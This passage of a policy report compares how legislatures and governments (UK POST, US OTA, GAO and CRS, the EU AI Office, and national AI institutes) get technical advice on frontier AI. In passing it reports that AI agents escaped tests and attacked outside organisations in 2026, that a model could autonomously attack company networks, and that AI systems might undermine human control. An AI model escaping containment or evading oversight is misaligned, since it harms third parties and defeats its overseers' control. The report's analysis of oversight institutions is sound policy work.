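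However, the total includes library briefings, which other parliamentary researchers write, and the citations could be to any of the roughly 1,100 items POST has published since 1989. The same article reports 112 citations outside Parliament and 190,000 website views in the first half of 2025, but these figures don't measure whether MPs learned anything.

According to Bennett, committees have used the briefings to choose subjects for inquiries, define terms, explain difficult ideas and supply facts in support of a recommendation. Choosing a subject is probably the most influential of these uses, because it determines what a committee will spend months investigating. Supplying facts may have less effect on the committee's decision. Bennett writes that POST's research "helps to build their case", and a committee may already have settled on its case.

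POST reported in a set of slides that, in an older survey of 52 randomly selected parliamentarians, 90% said they had used its work to inform debate in 2009, and half said they had used it in select committee work. With so small a sample, the second figure could easily be 14 percentage points too high or too low. The survey is also 17 years old, and people tend to answer generously when asked about a free service.

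This is good evidence that many members know and use POST, but weak evidence that POST changes their decisions. Nearly all of it comes from POST itself, and none of it compares what members did with what they would have done without a briefing. A stronger test would record a committee's questions and draft conclusions before and after its members read a briefing.

### What POST has published on AI

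Most of POST's AI briefings are about how people use the technology. In January 2024 it published a POSTnote on AI in schools, colleges and universities. In October 2024 it published several articles about issues that Parliament might face over the next five years. Its *Digital technologies* page lists four of these with AI in the title, on education, work, the creative industries, and ethics and regulation. Two POSTnotes on AI in mental healthcare followed in January 2025, and *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment* (2025) came out in December. In July 2026 POST published a Rapid Response on software that estimates a person's age from a photograph. It also has a glossary of AI terms.

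These are sensible choices for an office that serves every member. Constituents come across AI at work, at school and in the health service, and researchers have had time to study its effects there. POST's method is less suited to frontier models, because there may be little independent research for a fellow to review.

POST's *Artificial intelligence for cyber resilience*, a Rapid Response published on 8 June 2026, explains how organisations can use AI to keep their services running through a cyberattack. De Silva wrote it with a POST fellow and a senior parliamentary researcher. It discusses frontier AI in two paragraphs, in a section on obstacles to better security.

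Those paragraphs rely on published findings from the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI. POST quotes AISI's April conclusion that Claude Mythos Preview could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems, and adds that this prompted government departments to write an open letter to business leaders. The briefing gives members the most important result, but it does not mention that the model started with access to the network or that most of its attempts fell short of a full takeover. It also omits AISI's May update.

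Some of this is because the article is short and mainly about defence. It gives more space to "edge AI", meaning models that run on devices such as phones and laptops instead of in data centres. All nine experts whom POST thanks work at universities or the National Edge AI Hub, and none is from AISI or a frontier developer, which may have affected the emphasis. The article also uses AISI's current name in one place and, in another, the name it had dropped 16 months earlier. A reviewer from AISI would probably have caught this small mistake.

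The briefing is a useful pointer to AISI's report, but an MP could not use it to judge how dangerous the model was. POST has no models of its own to test and no right to ask a developer for one, so it could not have checked AISI's result. Because POST relies on what others publish, it has no government findings to summarise when the US administration stops CAISI from releasing an assessment or when AISI does not receive a new model.

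De Silva's next Rapid Response was about how quantum computers could break encryption, according to POST's *Varuna De Silva* page. It was published on 8 October, five days before AISI gave evidence to Byrne's committee. Quantum computing is a reasonable subject, but writing about it left De Silva less time for frontier AI, and POST has few other people who could cover both.

The parliamentary libraries have covered frontier AI in more depth. In January 2026 the Lords were due to debate a question from Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, about keeping advanced AI under control. The head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, had recently warned that autonomous systems might one day evade human oversight. The House of Lords Library prepared a briefing for the debate that takes about 15 minutes to read. It distinguishes between people gradually ceasing to supervise AI properly,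 perhaps because they trust it too much, and AI systems actively undermining human control. Its evidence comes from the International AI Safety Report and an AISI report published three weeks earlier. It cites POST mainly for a general explanation of AI from December 2023.

The Lords briefing also recorded what ministers had promised. In January 2025 the government said it intended to make AISI a statutory body, and a peer who read the briefing would have known to ask what had happened to the plan. Nobody could have learned to ask that by testing a model, and a library can answer it without technical staff.

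The Commons Library has also tied its research to business before the House. It briefed MPs for a debate on AI safety in December 2025 and published *AI regulation in the UK* in March 2026. A member who wants to understand a frontier AI debate next week should probably start with a library and go to POST for an expert.

### Offices in Germany and the European Parliament

Other parliaments arrange this work differently. Germany's Bundestag contracts it out to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which has run the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) since 1990. The institute's own scientists do much of the research and commission outside specialists for the rest. A full TAB study usually takes much longer than a POSTnote, often more than a year, so it can go into far more depth.

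TAB can also work faster when members need it to. Steffen Albrecht's TAB background paper on ChatGPT came out in April 2023, within five months of the chatbot's release. It covered how language models work, where people might use them and what effects they might have. Like POST's briefings, it relied on what others knew about the models.

The European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, known by its old initials, STOA, is made up of members of the parliament. They choose the subjects, parliamentary staff manage the projects, and outside researchers write most of the studies. In a 2020 STOA study of how the EU's data protection law applies to AI, Giovanni Sartor, a law professor at the European University Institute, concluded that organisations could use AI within the law but needed clearer guidance. POST would have reported such a conclusion as one expert's view.

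Commissioning research gives STOA access to specialists whom no parliament could employ full time. But STOA has to find and contract them before the research starts, so commissioning is a poor way to answer a question about a model released last week. POST's fellows are less experienced than a professor like Sartor, but they work inside Parliament and can ask members' staff what they need to know.

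Germany, the European Parliament and the UK all belong to EPTA, which has 14 full members and ten associates, including the United States. The network's shared database of members' projects and publications includes POST's briefing on cyber resilience. A parliamentary researcher in Athens or Oslo can save some work by using the briefing, but would still be relying on the same AISI test.

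## Where the US Congress gets its technical advice

The US Congress once had an office similar to POST, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), with about ten times the staff. Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Members now rely mainly on the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive, and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers members' questions. Both agencies are older than the OTA and have many other duties.

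### How OTA worked

In the 1960s the president had scientific advisers, but Congress had hardly any of its own. Senator Edward Bartlett described a problem in 1963 that anyone following the AI debate would recognise. He complained that committees often took expert advice on a research programme from "the very scientists who will spend the money", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

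Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 for early warning of the good and bad effects of new technology. A board of twelve legislators governed the office, with three Democrats and three Republicans from each chamber, so the majority party could not direct it alone. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed the director for up to six years, and the president had no say. The director also sat on the board but could not vote.

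A committee chair could ask for a study, acting alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or most of its members. The board could also start one, as could the director after consulting it. Other members of Congress had to persuade one of them.

OTA's staff then worked out the scope with contractors and outside advisers, collected evidence and expert opinion, and sent the draft to reviewers. OTA gave the finished report to the committee and could publish it unless national security or the board prevented this. The report set out Congress's options and the arguments for and against each, but did not recommend one.

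The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* gives an example from 1980, when Congress was considering whether to make manufacturers put chemical markers in explosives so that police could trace a bomb. The manufacturers said that markers were expensive and did not work. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) found that markers could help the police but had real safety and cost problems. Congress decided against the requirement, as the manufacturers wanted, but members had OTA's analysis and did not have to rely on the manufacturers' claims.

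OTA had more effect on lie-detector policy. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use lie detectors more widely to find leakers. OTA concluded that the machines could detect stress but could not reliably show whether lying had caused it, and Congress temporarily blocked the expansion. This is a clear case of instrumental use, although the New Republic article that describes it argues for reviving OTA and naturally picks good examples.

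OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $21 million in 1995. For most of its last decade, Congress limited OTA to 143 employees, but it also hired many contractors. OTA produced about 750 publications, from full assessments to background papers.

### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of both chambers in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, starting with Congress's own staff. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was small and had few constituents to defend it. The Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of OTA's duties, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written at the time.

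Budget cutting explains when the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was closed, but members of Congress had complained about it for years. The most common complaint, from supporters as well as opponents, was that it was slow. A full assessment often took 18 months or more. Robert Walker, a former Republican chair of the House Science Committee, said that too many reports arrived well after Congress had made its decision.

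OTA's defenders replied that it also gave briefings, testimony and shorter papers, and that its reports stayed useful for years. In November 2001, after someone had mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, members of Congress turned to an OTA report from 1993. That report was still useful because anthrax had changed little in eight years, whereas a report on the leading AI models would go out of date within months.

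Critics also said that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the 1995 spending bill in the House, praised OTA's staff but said that GAO and the Congressional Research Service "can do the same thing". Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, answered that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists.

Inouye seems to have been right about GAO, which did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002 and had published only 16 by April 2020. But Congress did not look very hard for a replacement for OTA. Its requests to the National Academies, the country's main scientific academies, rose to 59 in 1997–98 but had fallen back to the usual 22 or so by 2001–02. Members may have found the academies too slow or expensive, or may have missed OTA less than its supporters expected.

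The most damaging complaint was about bias. In 1984 an OTA study cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused at least one OTA division of putting the political aim of discrediting the plan ahead of balanced analysis. Three outside analysts reviewed the study for OTA's director and commended it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, later said that the technology clearly would not work as claimed and that OTA had said so for that reason.

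An even split on the board could not prevent this kind of dispute, because a finding that embarrasses a president will look partisan to his supporters even if it is correct. Democrats also dominated Congress throughout OTA's existence, so they chaired most of the committees that requested studies. But in 1993 the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the more liberal Brookings Institution jointly concluded that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible.

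Amo Houghton, a Republican, tried to save a smaller version of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by moving it into the Congressional Research Service and cutting its budget by about a third. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the two agencies worked so differently that a merger would damage the research service, and the plan did not become law. Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created OTA, so the office still exists in law but has no money, staff or board.

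### GAO's science team and the Congressional Research Service

GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA) in 2019, at Congress's request. The team had 49 staff that year, and 116 in 2021 according to GAO (2022). In March 2025, GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected 175 by the end of the year.

The team may not have reached that size. In June 2026, Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* put it at "more than 100". In June 2025, a House subcommittee had voted to cut GAO's budget by 48%. MeriTalk's *GAO Chief* quotes Gene Dodaro, then GAO's head, warning that its science and technology capacity "would regress". GAO escaped the cut, but almost 200 people had left the agency by March 2026 after the funding fights, according to FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures*.

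STAA's main reports are technology assessments, which explain a technology in depth and list policy options. It published 32 between 2019 and March 2025. It also publishes two-page summaries called Science & Tech Spotlights, which typically take three months to write. Its audits of federal science programmes recommend changes, which OTA's reports did not. By March 2025 it had made 210 recommendations in these audits, and agencies had carried out 94.

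Advising on draft bills may be some of the most useful work the Government Accountability Office (GAO) does on AI, because it can influence the law directly. In 2023 and 2024, GAO's experts advised eight committees and the staff of five members on 17 draft bills. They helped one committee's staff for six months while it prepared several AI bills, sometimes replying within 24 hours. Outsiders can't see what GAO told the staff or what the staff did with the advice.

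GAO can also arrange tests. For a 2023 audit, it bought 12 prenatal supplements in shops and paid an accredited laboratory to analyse them. Eleven did not fully match their labels. GAO could probably test AI models sold to the public in a similar way and compare the results with their developers' claims. It would still need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

The Congressional Research Service is part of the Library of Congress and works only for Congress. In 2020 it had about 600 staff, including roughly 320 analysts and lawyers, who spend much of their time answering confidential questions from members and their staff. It has no mandate to carry out technology assessments. In 1999 it moved most of its science analysts into teams that cover subjects such as energy or health. Peter Blair, who wrote a book about the Office of Technology Assessment, thinks this weakened the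 service's coverage of science policy, while the service's managers thought it made the analysis more complete.

*AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, which a Congressional Research Service economist wrote in August 2026, is a typical recent briefing. It describes a Senate bill that would make certain AI companies transfer half their equity to a public fund, compares this with the government's existing stakes in companies such as Intel, and lists points for Congress to consider. A member could use it to prepare for a debate in ten minutes, but it does not cover what AI models can do.

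| Source of advice | Who can ask | How long it takes | What Congress gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA assessment (until 1995) | A committee chair, the board, or the director after consulting the board | Often 18 months or more | Options, with no recommendation |
| GAO technology assessment | Committees and members; GAO can also start one itself | Up to eight months for the current one on AI, if GAO finishes it in 2026 | Policy options |
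| GAO technical consultation | Committees, members and their staff | From 24 hours | Informal help, for example with a draft bill |
| Congressional Research Service | Committees, members and their staff | Hours to weeks; some reports take months | Analysis, with no recommendation |
| National Academies study | Congress, usually through a contract with an agency | About 18 months, often after six to nine months of contracting | Experts' agreed recommendations |

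### Who chooses the head of GAO

The head of GAO, the Comptroller General, serves for 15 years, longer than any president. By law, a commission of ten members of Congress recommends at least three people to the president, who then nominates someone for the Senate to vote on. Dodaro got the job in 2010 after a year-long search in which 13 people were interviewed, and no senator objected.

The head of GAO retired in December 2025. To replace him, President Trump has nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official at the White House budget office, which also clears CAISI's testimony to Congress. GAO has found a dozen times that the budget office broke the law on withholding money. IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026) reports that Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee handling the nomination, said the commission never met to discuss candidates.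 The committee approved Ueland by eight votes to seven on 1 December, and the full Senate still has to vote.

Ueland promised to be nonpartisan and said he was not "a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody". WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'* reports that Senator James Lankford, a Republican who supports him, thought the White House had followed the letter of the law but was less sure it had followed the spirit.

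The choice of Comptroller General matters for advice on AI because GAO often starts technology assessments on its own initiative, and the Comptroller General has the final say over that work. GAO is also the agency best placed to tell Congress how well CAISI is working, and it has already audited research security at NIST, CAISI's parent agency. A long term protects a Comptroller General from presidents who want a different one, but it would also make a partisan appointment hard to undo.

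### Three publications on AI and cybersecurity

In May 2026 GAO published a framework for judging how competitive the United States is in AI. An analyst chooses an outcome to assess, picks indicators, analyses the data and draws up policy options. The indicators fall under four headings: science and technology, people, governance and the economy (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Unveils Framework to Assess AI Competitiveness*). The framework contains no assessment of its own, so a member of Congress who wants to know whether the United States is ahead of China still needs someone to apply it.

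STAA also began a technology assessment of AI and cybersecurity that month. It covers how AI has changed what attackers can do, how defenders use it, what difficulties they face and what policymakers could do to help. In early September, EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity Technology Assessment* listed the assessment's end date only as 2026.

AISI and POST published on the same broad subject in the spring, so it is possible to compare how quickly the three kinds of adviser work:

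| Publication | Timing | Main question | What the other two do not offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview | 13 April 2026, six days after Anthropic announced the model | Can this model carry out a cyberattack by itself? | New test results |
| POST's Rapid Response | 8 June 2026, about two months after the announcement | How can AI help organisations keep running during an attack? | A short explanation written for a legislature |
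| GAO's technology assessment | Begun in May 2026, with an end date in 2026 | How is AI changing attack and defence, and what could policymakers do? | Policy options for Congress |

AISI had tested Mythos Preview before the announcement, so its work took longer than the six days the dates suggest. Not all three were responding to Mythos. POST's article was about resilience and mentioned the model only briefly, and EPTA's description of GAO's project does not mention it.

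The order still makes sense, because AISI had to produce a result before POST could summarise it, and GAO needs evidence from many sources to compare policies. If GAO finishes in December, its work will have taken seven or eight months, and any figures on a particular model will be old by then. But advice on how agencies should share information about attacks, for example, could stay useful for years, and neither AISI's test nor POST's article would help Congress much with that question.

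Members who need an answer sooner can request a consultation from GAO or ask the Congressional Research Service. In April, both would have had to rely on AISI or Anthropic to tell members what Mythos Preview could do.

### Task forces, forums and fellowships

Congress has also set up temporary groups to learn about AI. In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine AI Insight Forums, where senators heard from technology executives, academics and campaigners in meetings closed to the public. In May 2024 he and three colleagues published a policy roadmap that called for $32 billion a year in spending on non-defence AI research and left most of the legislation to committees.

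The House created an AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats in February 2024. The task force published a report with 66 findings and 89 recommendations that December, then disbanded. Jay Obernolte, its Republican co-chair, has since sponsored the bill to put CAISI into law and co-written the main House draft on frontier AI. In January 2026 he told a hearing that the task force had shown him the importance of American leadership in AI (Lima-Strong, 2026, in *Transcript*). The task force probably helped him find Democrats to work with, but it did not make him an expert, since he already had a master's degree in AI.

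Fellowships bring in people with technical training for a limited time. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, trains existing staff instead. Critics object that such programmes often have links to the technology industry. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks they do more good than harm, especially if fellows stay in government, but he told Transformer that Congress could hire these people itself.

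A fellow can be in the room while a member negotiates a bill, which GAO's staff rarely are, but the office may lose its only technical adviser when the fellowship ends. Congress can also lose expertise when a task force ends, because members who have spent a year learning about AI return to committees that may have no role in AI policy.

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and may set up a more permanent body. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against it because it would take away some of their authority.

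### Reviving OTA or strengthening GAO

On 29 October 2026 Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced the latest bill to revive OTA, with three other Democrats and Obernolte. H.R. 10946 would amend the 1972 act and rename the office the Congressional Office of Technology. The evenly split board would return and would approve major assessments. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* describes several changes that respond to the old complaints:

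- **Slowness:** any member or committee could ask for technical help without the board's approval, and the office would have to reply within 14 days.
- **Bias:** the board would try to balance the number of assessments requested by each party, and would publish the director's yearly report on the figures.
- **Duplication:** the office would coordinate its assessments with GAO and the Congressional Research Service.

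The office could also borrow scientists and engineers from universities or companies for up to a year, which would bring in recent experience of AI. The bill would require safeguards against conflicts of interest.

The bill provides no money. The most recent request was for $6 million, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*. OTA's last budget would be worth about $45 million today, and Zach Graves, who has long argued for reviving the office, told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. With $6 million a year, the new office could probably answer some questions within 14 days or write a few long assessments, but would struggle to do both.

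Supporters of reviving OTA argue that GAO is mainly an auditor and has an auditor's culture. An auditor checks whether an agency has followed the rules or spent money well, while OTA asked what a technology might do to society and what Congress could do about it. Kosar calls STAA "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. The dispute over Ueland gives supporters another argument, because legislators from both parties would choose a revived OTA's director without a presidential nomination.

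The case for GAO is mostly practical, since STAA already has staff, a long list of publications and relationships with committees. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, in a study for Congress, recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a small office to help committees recruit science advisers. Its panel did not assess whether to revive OTA, mainly because Congress had spent two decades building up GAO instead. By its own assessment, GAO has since substantially closed the gaps the study found.

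Congress could make STAA more secure by establishing it in law, so that a future Comptroller General could not simply close it. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026) proposes a bill to do this, but in July the bill still needed sponsors in both chambers. Even if the bill passed, Congress would have to fund the team every year.

A revived OTA would have less of an advantage on frontier AI than its supporters suggest. The 1972 act bars the office from running laboratories or test facilities, which could stop it from testing models itself unless Congress changes that rule. It would depend on CAISI and the developers for results, as GAO does now. The act does require executive agencies to give OTA information on request, so the office could ask for the assessments CAISI may no longer publish. But GAO has similar rights, and Peters says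 the budget office has still refused to cooperate with GAO's audits.

Both sides may also be overlooking a simpler problem, the shortage of committee staff who would read a report from either agency and turn it into a bill. The number of committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015. Hiring an AI specialist for each committee that handles AI would cost far less than $100 million, and those specialists could make better use of what GAO already provides.

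Congress is very unlikely to pass H.R. 10946 before it lapses on 3 January 2027. The closest OTA has recently come to revival was in 2019, when a Democratic House approved $6 million for it, but the final spending law left the money out. Democratic control of both chambers from January should help, although OTA stayed closed when Democrats controlled both in 2021 and 2022.

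## Other designs: the EU AI Office, other national institutes and international panels

AISI and CAISI can test a model but can't order its developer to do anything. The EU has put its technical staff in the AI Office, the part of the European Commission (the EU's executive) that enforces the 2024 AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models.

### What the AI Office can demand

All developers of general-purpose models must document them. Developers of the most advanced ones, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm, for example from cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

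Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the EU AI Office's powers as escalating from asking for information, to examining the model itself, to ordering changes.

| Article | What it provides | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | A scientific panel of independent experts | 60 experts appointed in June |
| 90 | Formal alerts from the panel to the AI Office | None announced |
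| 91 | Demands for documents and information | Several rounds since August |
| 92 | Evaluations of a model by the AI Office or its experts | None announced |
| 93 | Orders to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| 101 | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

Article 92 matters most for technical advice, because an evaluation can give officials results that the developer did not select. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to establish whether the developer is complying, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

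The access could go well beyond what AISI gets by agreement. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lists the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, and allows officials to request every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Officials can also make the developer stop logging what they do with the model, which would prevent the developer from learning the test questions.

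The Commission can keep a model off the EU market before finishing or even formally opening a case, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the rules.

The office has few staff for the powers it holds. In July it had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. AISI, which does not enforce any laws, has roughly 100. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. A Pour Demain report cited by Christoph recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

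### Does the law cover a model that is still being tested?

AISI's most useful tests take place before release. The AI Office may have less power at that stage, because the AI Act contains exemptions for research. This became a practical question in summer 2026, when AI agents broke out of tests and attacked other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some argue that it applies only to models already on the market.

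Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who offered a compromise. The Commission won't apply the rules while a model is in testing, but it will if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, unnamed sources suggest another possible argument, that the escapes were a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Neither argument seems to have reached a court.

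On the official's reading, the EU could respond to a model's escape but could not examine the model beforehand. The EU would also struggle when companies use their most capable models internally for months, a problem that AISI described to the Prime Minister in November. If a developer keeps a model in its own California offices, it is doubtful that the AI Office could demand access to it. Legal access therefore has a clear advantage over voluntary access once a model is on sale in Europe, but a much smaller one before then.

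### What the AI Office has done so far

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before the public learned of them, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They said this on 31 July, two days before the Commission could fine anyone, so the threat of an immediate penalty can't explain the companies' openness. (Knowing that the powers were about to start may have helped.)

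The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later in August. It asked leading developers about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. It also sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely to be right, since Mätzler's firm represents developers and 29 August was a Saturday.

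In the autumn the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the incidents. It wanted to know about every case in which a model had broken containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that the office had sent its latest questions on Friday 6 November. She said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Her explanation, reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), was that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

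A company required to report incidents can only report what it knows. Although the EU has the strongest legal powers of any government discussed here, in some cases it relied on newspaper reports that any backbench MP could read.

Some coverage made the requests sound more serious than they were. Constantin, relaying a Euronews report, described the AI Office as investigating the two companies. In December a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January.

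Those proceedings could start a trade dispute with the United States. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and he threatened retaliation after it fined Google €890 million under a different law. The Commission doesn't need a developer's goodwill, but the risk of a dispute may make it hesitate to use its power.

### The scientific panel

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also advises the AI Office. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Its members serve renewable two-year terms, and most work in academia. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland is the chair.

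Each EU country, along with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, should have between one and three nationals on the panel if suitable candidates apply, and their nationals must make up at least four-fifths of the panel. Kai Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, wrote that member states had pressed the Commission to include these quotas. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), he doubted that very small countries could each supply an expert on advanced AI, and wanted people who had tested frontier models independently of the companies that develop them.

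Despite the quotas, some specialists of the kind Zenner had in mind joined the panel, including Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave, who run the testing organisations Apollo Research and FAR.AI, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field. Of the 60 members, 49 are nationals of EU countries, Norway or Iceland, only one more than the minimum, so the quotas did limit the choice of foreign experts.

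The panel's strongest tool is a qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. The panel can send one when it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the stricter duties, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 90*. It works in four steps:

1. At least 31 of the 60 members vote for the alert, which must set out the facts and the reasons.
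2. The AI Office has two weeks to deal with it, although the period does not count as started until the office has all the information it asks for.
3. The office either closes the alert or decides to act, for example by demanding documents or evaluating the model.
4. If it acts, it informs the member states' AI Board first, and a panel member advises on the measures.

Neither the alert procedure nor the panel's list of things to publish mentions the European Parliament. Members of the Parliament can question the Commission, much as MPs question ministers, but nobody has to tell them about an alert.

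If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the AI Office to get information from a developer, but the office can refuse. If the office agrees, only the member leading the task and the colleagues assigned to it (normally two) may see the documents, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). This protects trade secrets, but it could be a serious problem for an alert based on confidential evidence, because nearly all members would be voting on documents they had not read.

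So far the panel has mostly helped the office ask better questions. It held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October about the summer's incidents and AI that improves itself. Members then contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. On 23 November, they met in person for the first time and discussed what to work on.

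### The cost of advising an enforcer

A developer can be fairly frank with AISI about a weakness because AISI can't fine the company, but anything it tells the AI Office could become evidence against it. The developer's lawyers will probably want to check its answers to the AI Office first, and an engineer who would have discussed a failed test over the phone may say nothing. There is no good evidence yet on how often this happens. The July briefings suggest that companies will still volunteer bad news when it is about to become public anyway.

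The AI Office's enforcement role also affects its advisers. The office and the Commission's research centre run the panel's secretariat. The Commission chooses which members work on each task and pays them only for tasks the office requested. The office has also made Alessandro Abate, a panel member and Oxford professor, its Lead Scientific Adviser. He could help the office with a test while sitting on the panel that is supposed to warn it independently. The Commission must consider such conflicts when it assigns work, and members can still start an alert themselves.

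A scientist advising a legislature can simply say that the evidence is weak. In an enforcement case, the developer's lawyers could use that statement to defeat a fine, so officials have a reason to prefer advisers who sound certain. Enforcement also encourages caution, because a claim that the developer can challenge in court needs better support than one in a briefing.

The EU's arrangement looks better for finding out about models already on sale, while AISI's looks better for learning about a model early from a company that wants help. In principle, a country could have both by giving a regulator the legal powers and keeping a separate institute with no power to punish, although companies would want to know what the institute tells the regulator.

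### Institutes in other countries

Most other governments have chosen something smaller and closer to research. Four examples differ in where the institute sits and what it does:

| Country | Host | Size or money | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body | A few dozen staff | Coordinates ministries; writes guides to testing |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the centre, committed in 2022 | Research and testing methods; leads joint tests |
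| Canada | The federal industry department | C$50 million over five years | Funds research through CIFAR, a research charity, and the National Research Council |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory | About 30 staff planned at its launch in 2024 | Research and evaluation |

Japan's institute, set up in February 2024, brings together officials from many ministries so that those such as health and transport don't each develop their own way to test a chatbot. It was not designed to compete with AISI at finding dangerous capabilities in unreleased models. Singapore's government gave the job to an existing university centre, so its institute was easy to start and had researchers immediately. Canada spends much of its institute's money on outside academics, who can study a question for years but are less useful to a minister who needs an answer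 within days.

South Korea comes closest to what AISI's supporters want, because its institute appears in statute. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, says that the science minister *may* operate an AI safety research institute and lists its tasks, so a later minister could probably shrink it without breaking the law. The Act also requires operators of very large AI systems to assess the systems' risks and send the results to the minister. As in the EU, they owe this legal duty to a government department.

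None of the four was set up to serve a legislature, so members of Japan's Diet or Canada's House of Commons depend on publications and ministers, much as British MPs do.

### The international network

Few of these institutes could test every important model alone, so they share methods. Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The new name omits "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from theirs. The United States stayed in the network, and Christoph still listed it as a member in May 2026.

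The network's joint tests have mostly been about testing methods. In one, published in 2025, institutes tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Farsi, Malay and Swahili. They translated the same harmful requests into each language, had another AI model grade the answers, and asked people to check the grades. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, and the AI grader sometimes disagreed with the human reviewers. These findings could help a Kenyan or Malaysian legislator, because safety claims based on English tests may not hold for their constituents.

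A later exercise tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of private data and cyberattacks. The institutes also learned more from it about how to test agents than about which models were dangerous. Test settings, such as the number of attempts allowed, can change an agent's score, so results from two countries are hard to compare unless both used the same settings.

The institutes could run the language tests without asking any developer, because both models' weights were available to download. Membership of the network gives no country a right to see an unreleased American model. During the access dispute of September 2026, the UK was coordinating the network and the US was a member.

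### Expert panels

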